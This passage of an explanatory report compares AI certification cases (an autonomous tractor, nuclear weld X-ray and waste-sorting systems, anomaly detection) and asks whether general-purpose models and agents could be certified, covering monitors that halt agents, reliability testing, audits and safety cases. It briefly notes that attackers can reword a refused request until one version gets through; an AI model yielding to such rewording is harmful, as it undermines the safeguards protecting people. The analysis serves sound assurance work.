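One proposal is to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. For example, the heat the cooling water carries away should match the heat the reactor produces, whatever the AI concludes about the sensors. The same proposal includes tight limits to keep the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

OECD NEA reports that the group recommended further work on standards for checking AI, the practical limits of its use and managing residual risk. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* says the next round was to take up a new topic, with a workshop in Korea in May 2026. The hypothetical system is therefore not a candidate for approval.

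### What the cases have in common

| | Oxa tractor | Weld X-rays | Waste sorting | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Certificate | Exercise | Exercise | Exercise on a hypothetical system |
| **Operational design domain** | Ports, distribution centres, industrial yards | X-rays of welds | Particular items of waste | Plant data like the training data |
| **Natural safe state** | Stop | Send the film to a radiographer | Leave the item for manual sorting | Rely on conventional monitoring |
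| **Independent protection** | Not public | Radiographer, for a sample of cleared films | Gamma detector, for identified items | Fixed rules or a physics model |
| **Freedom to update** | Depends on the certification procedure | Fixed model, with new tests in proportion to the change | Same as for welds | Not settled |

In every case, the AI does one job in a limited domain, and a person or another system can take over when it stops. The three nuclear systems also do not need to respond immediately, since a doubtful X-ray can be read just as well the next day. The tractor has to react within seconds, which makes it the most demanding case in the table. It is also the only certified one.

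This case also has the least public evidence about how the AI performs. The record so far shows that one certifier accepted a learned safety function for work in yards, but not what evidence persuaded it. Acceptance in one setting also doesn't automatically carry over to another. ONR expects developers to reassess the assurance case when they move an AI system to a new application, even if it performs a similar function.

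### Could a general-purpose model get a certificate?

General-purpose models can answer questions, write software and, as agents, operate other programs. They have difficulty meeting the first technical row of the table because users choose the task after the developer has released the model. A rule that confines a machine to its "defined task and movement space" means little if nobody has defined the task. The British sandbox excluded general-purpose models. ONR notes that a person can check a narrow model's reading of an X-ray more easily than the output of a multi-purpose generative model.

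A safe state is often missing as well. Suppose an agent is moving the nuclear site's maintenance records to a new database, and a monitor stops it halfway. The brake inspections are now split between the two databases, and a technician who checks only one may conclude that a vehicle is overdue for inspection or, worse, has no open faults. Stopping an agent also does not recall an email it has sent or reverse a purchase. The developers would have to create a safe state for each task, for instance by letting the agent work on a copy until a person approves the result.

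Reliability measurements help, but they apply only to the tasks researchers test. Rabanser and colleagues measure several properties of agents, including consistency, which matters because a good average can hide frequent failures. An agent that completes a task correctly 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of completing 20 independent runs without an error.

An assessor who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 runs of a task without a failure. If results do not carry over between tasks, testing a hundred tasks takes 300,000 runs. Even then, the next user may bring a task nobody tested. When the provider releases a new model, the assessor has to recheck most of this evidence.

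The way around this is to certify an application that contains the model. The nuclear site could let a general-purpose model plan the vehicle's deliveries, but allow it to choose only from 12 approved routes at approved times. A small conventional program would reject any other plan. The assessor would check the routes, the times and the program, and could ignore how the model makes its choice. The site could replace the model without a new assessment. But this argument works because the model has little freedom, and it covers less as the model is given more freedom.

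### Tests, audits and certificates

Germany's testing organisations want independent checks on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper by TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent testing, more testing expertise and a binding international safety framework. A TÜV-Verband press release asks for independent checks on powerful models before they enter the market. The association's members sell testing services and would gain from such a rule, but that does not invalidate the case for outside testers.

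It is less clear what a model would have to do to pass. Testers can check for a particular danger, such as whether the model helps people make a weapon, without knowing how customers will use the model. Passing would have some value, but it would not justify using the model to brake a vehicle or run a pump.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit examines the developer rather than certifying a product, so a developer could pass in March and release a model in April that no outsider has assessed for any specific job. The UN driving rules, by contrast, cover both the company and the vehicle.

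### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Safety cases are the most promising form of assurance for general-purpose models, because developers can write one without waiting for a standard or a complete list of failure modes. A safety case might claim that a model cannot cause a certain harm, or that its safeguards would prevent that harm. Reviewers can then challenge a specific claim or the argument behind it, which they cannot do with a test score alone.

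Bloomfield and Rushby support this use of safety cases, but they warn that AI developers tend to define the system too narrowly. A case that covers only the model omits the databases the model can change and the staff who act on its answers. They also worry that developers do not work out which risks are tolerable. "Low risk" could mean one serious accident a year across all users or one a century, and the second claim needs a hundred times as much evidence.

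They also warn that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday software does, and that everyday methods cannot provide it. Testing an agent on 300 tasks without a failure may be careful work by ordinary standards, but at 95 percent confidence it rules out only failure rates above one in 100.

More testing helps only if a theory connects the tests with later behaviour, and Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI assurance lacks such a theory. For the weld system, the theory can simply be that future X-rays will come from the same equipment and show the same kinds of weld as the test images, which an inspector can check. For a general-purpose model, even 10,000 harmful requests that it correctly refused may not represent the next one, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.
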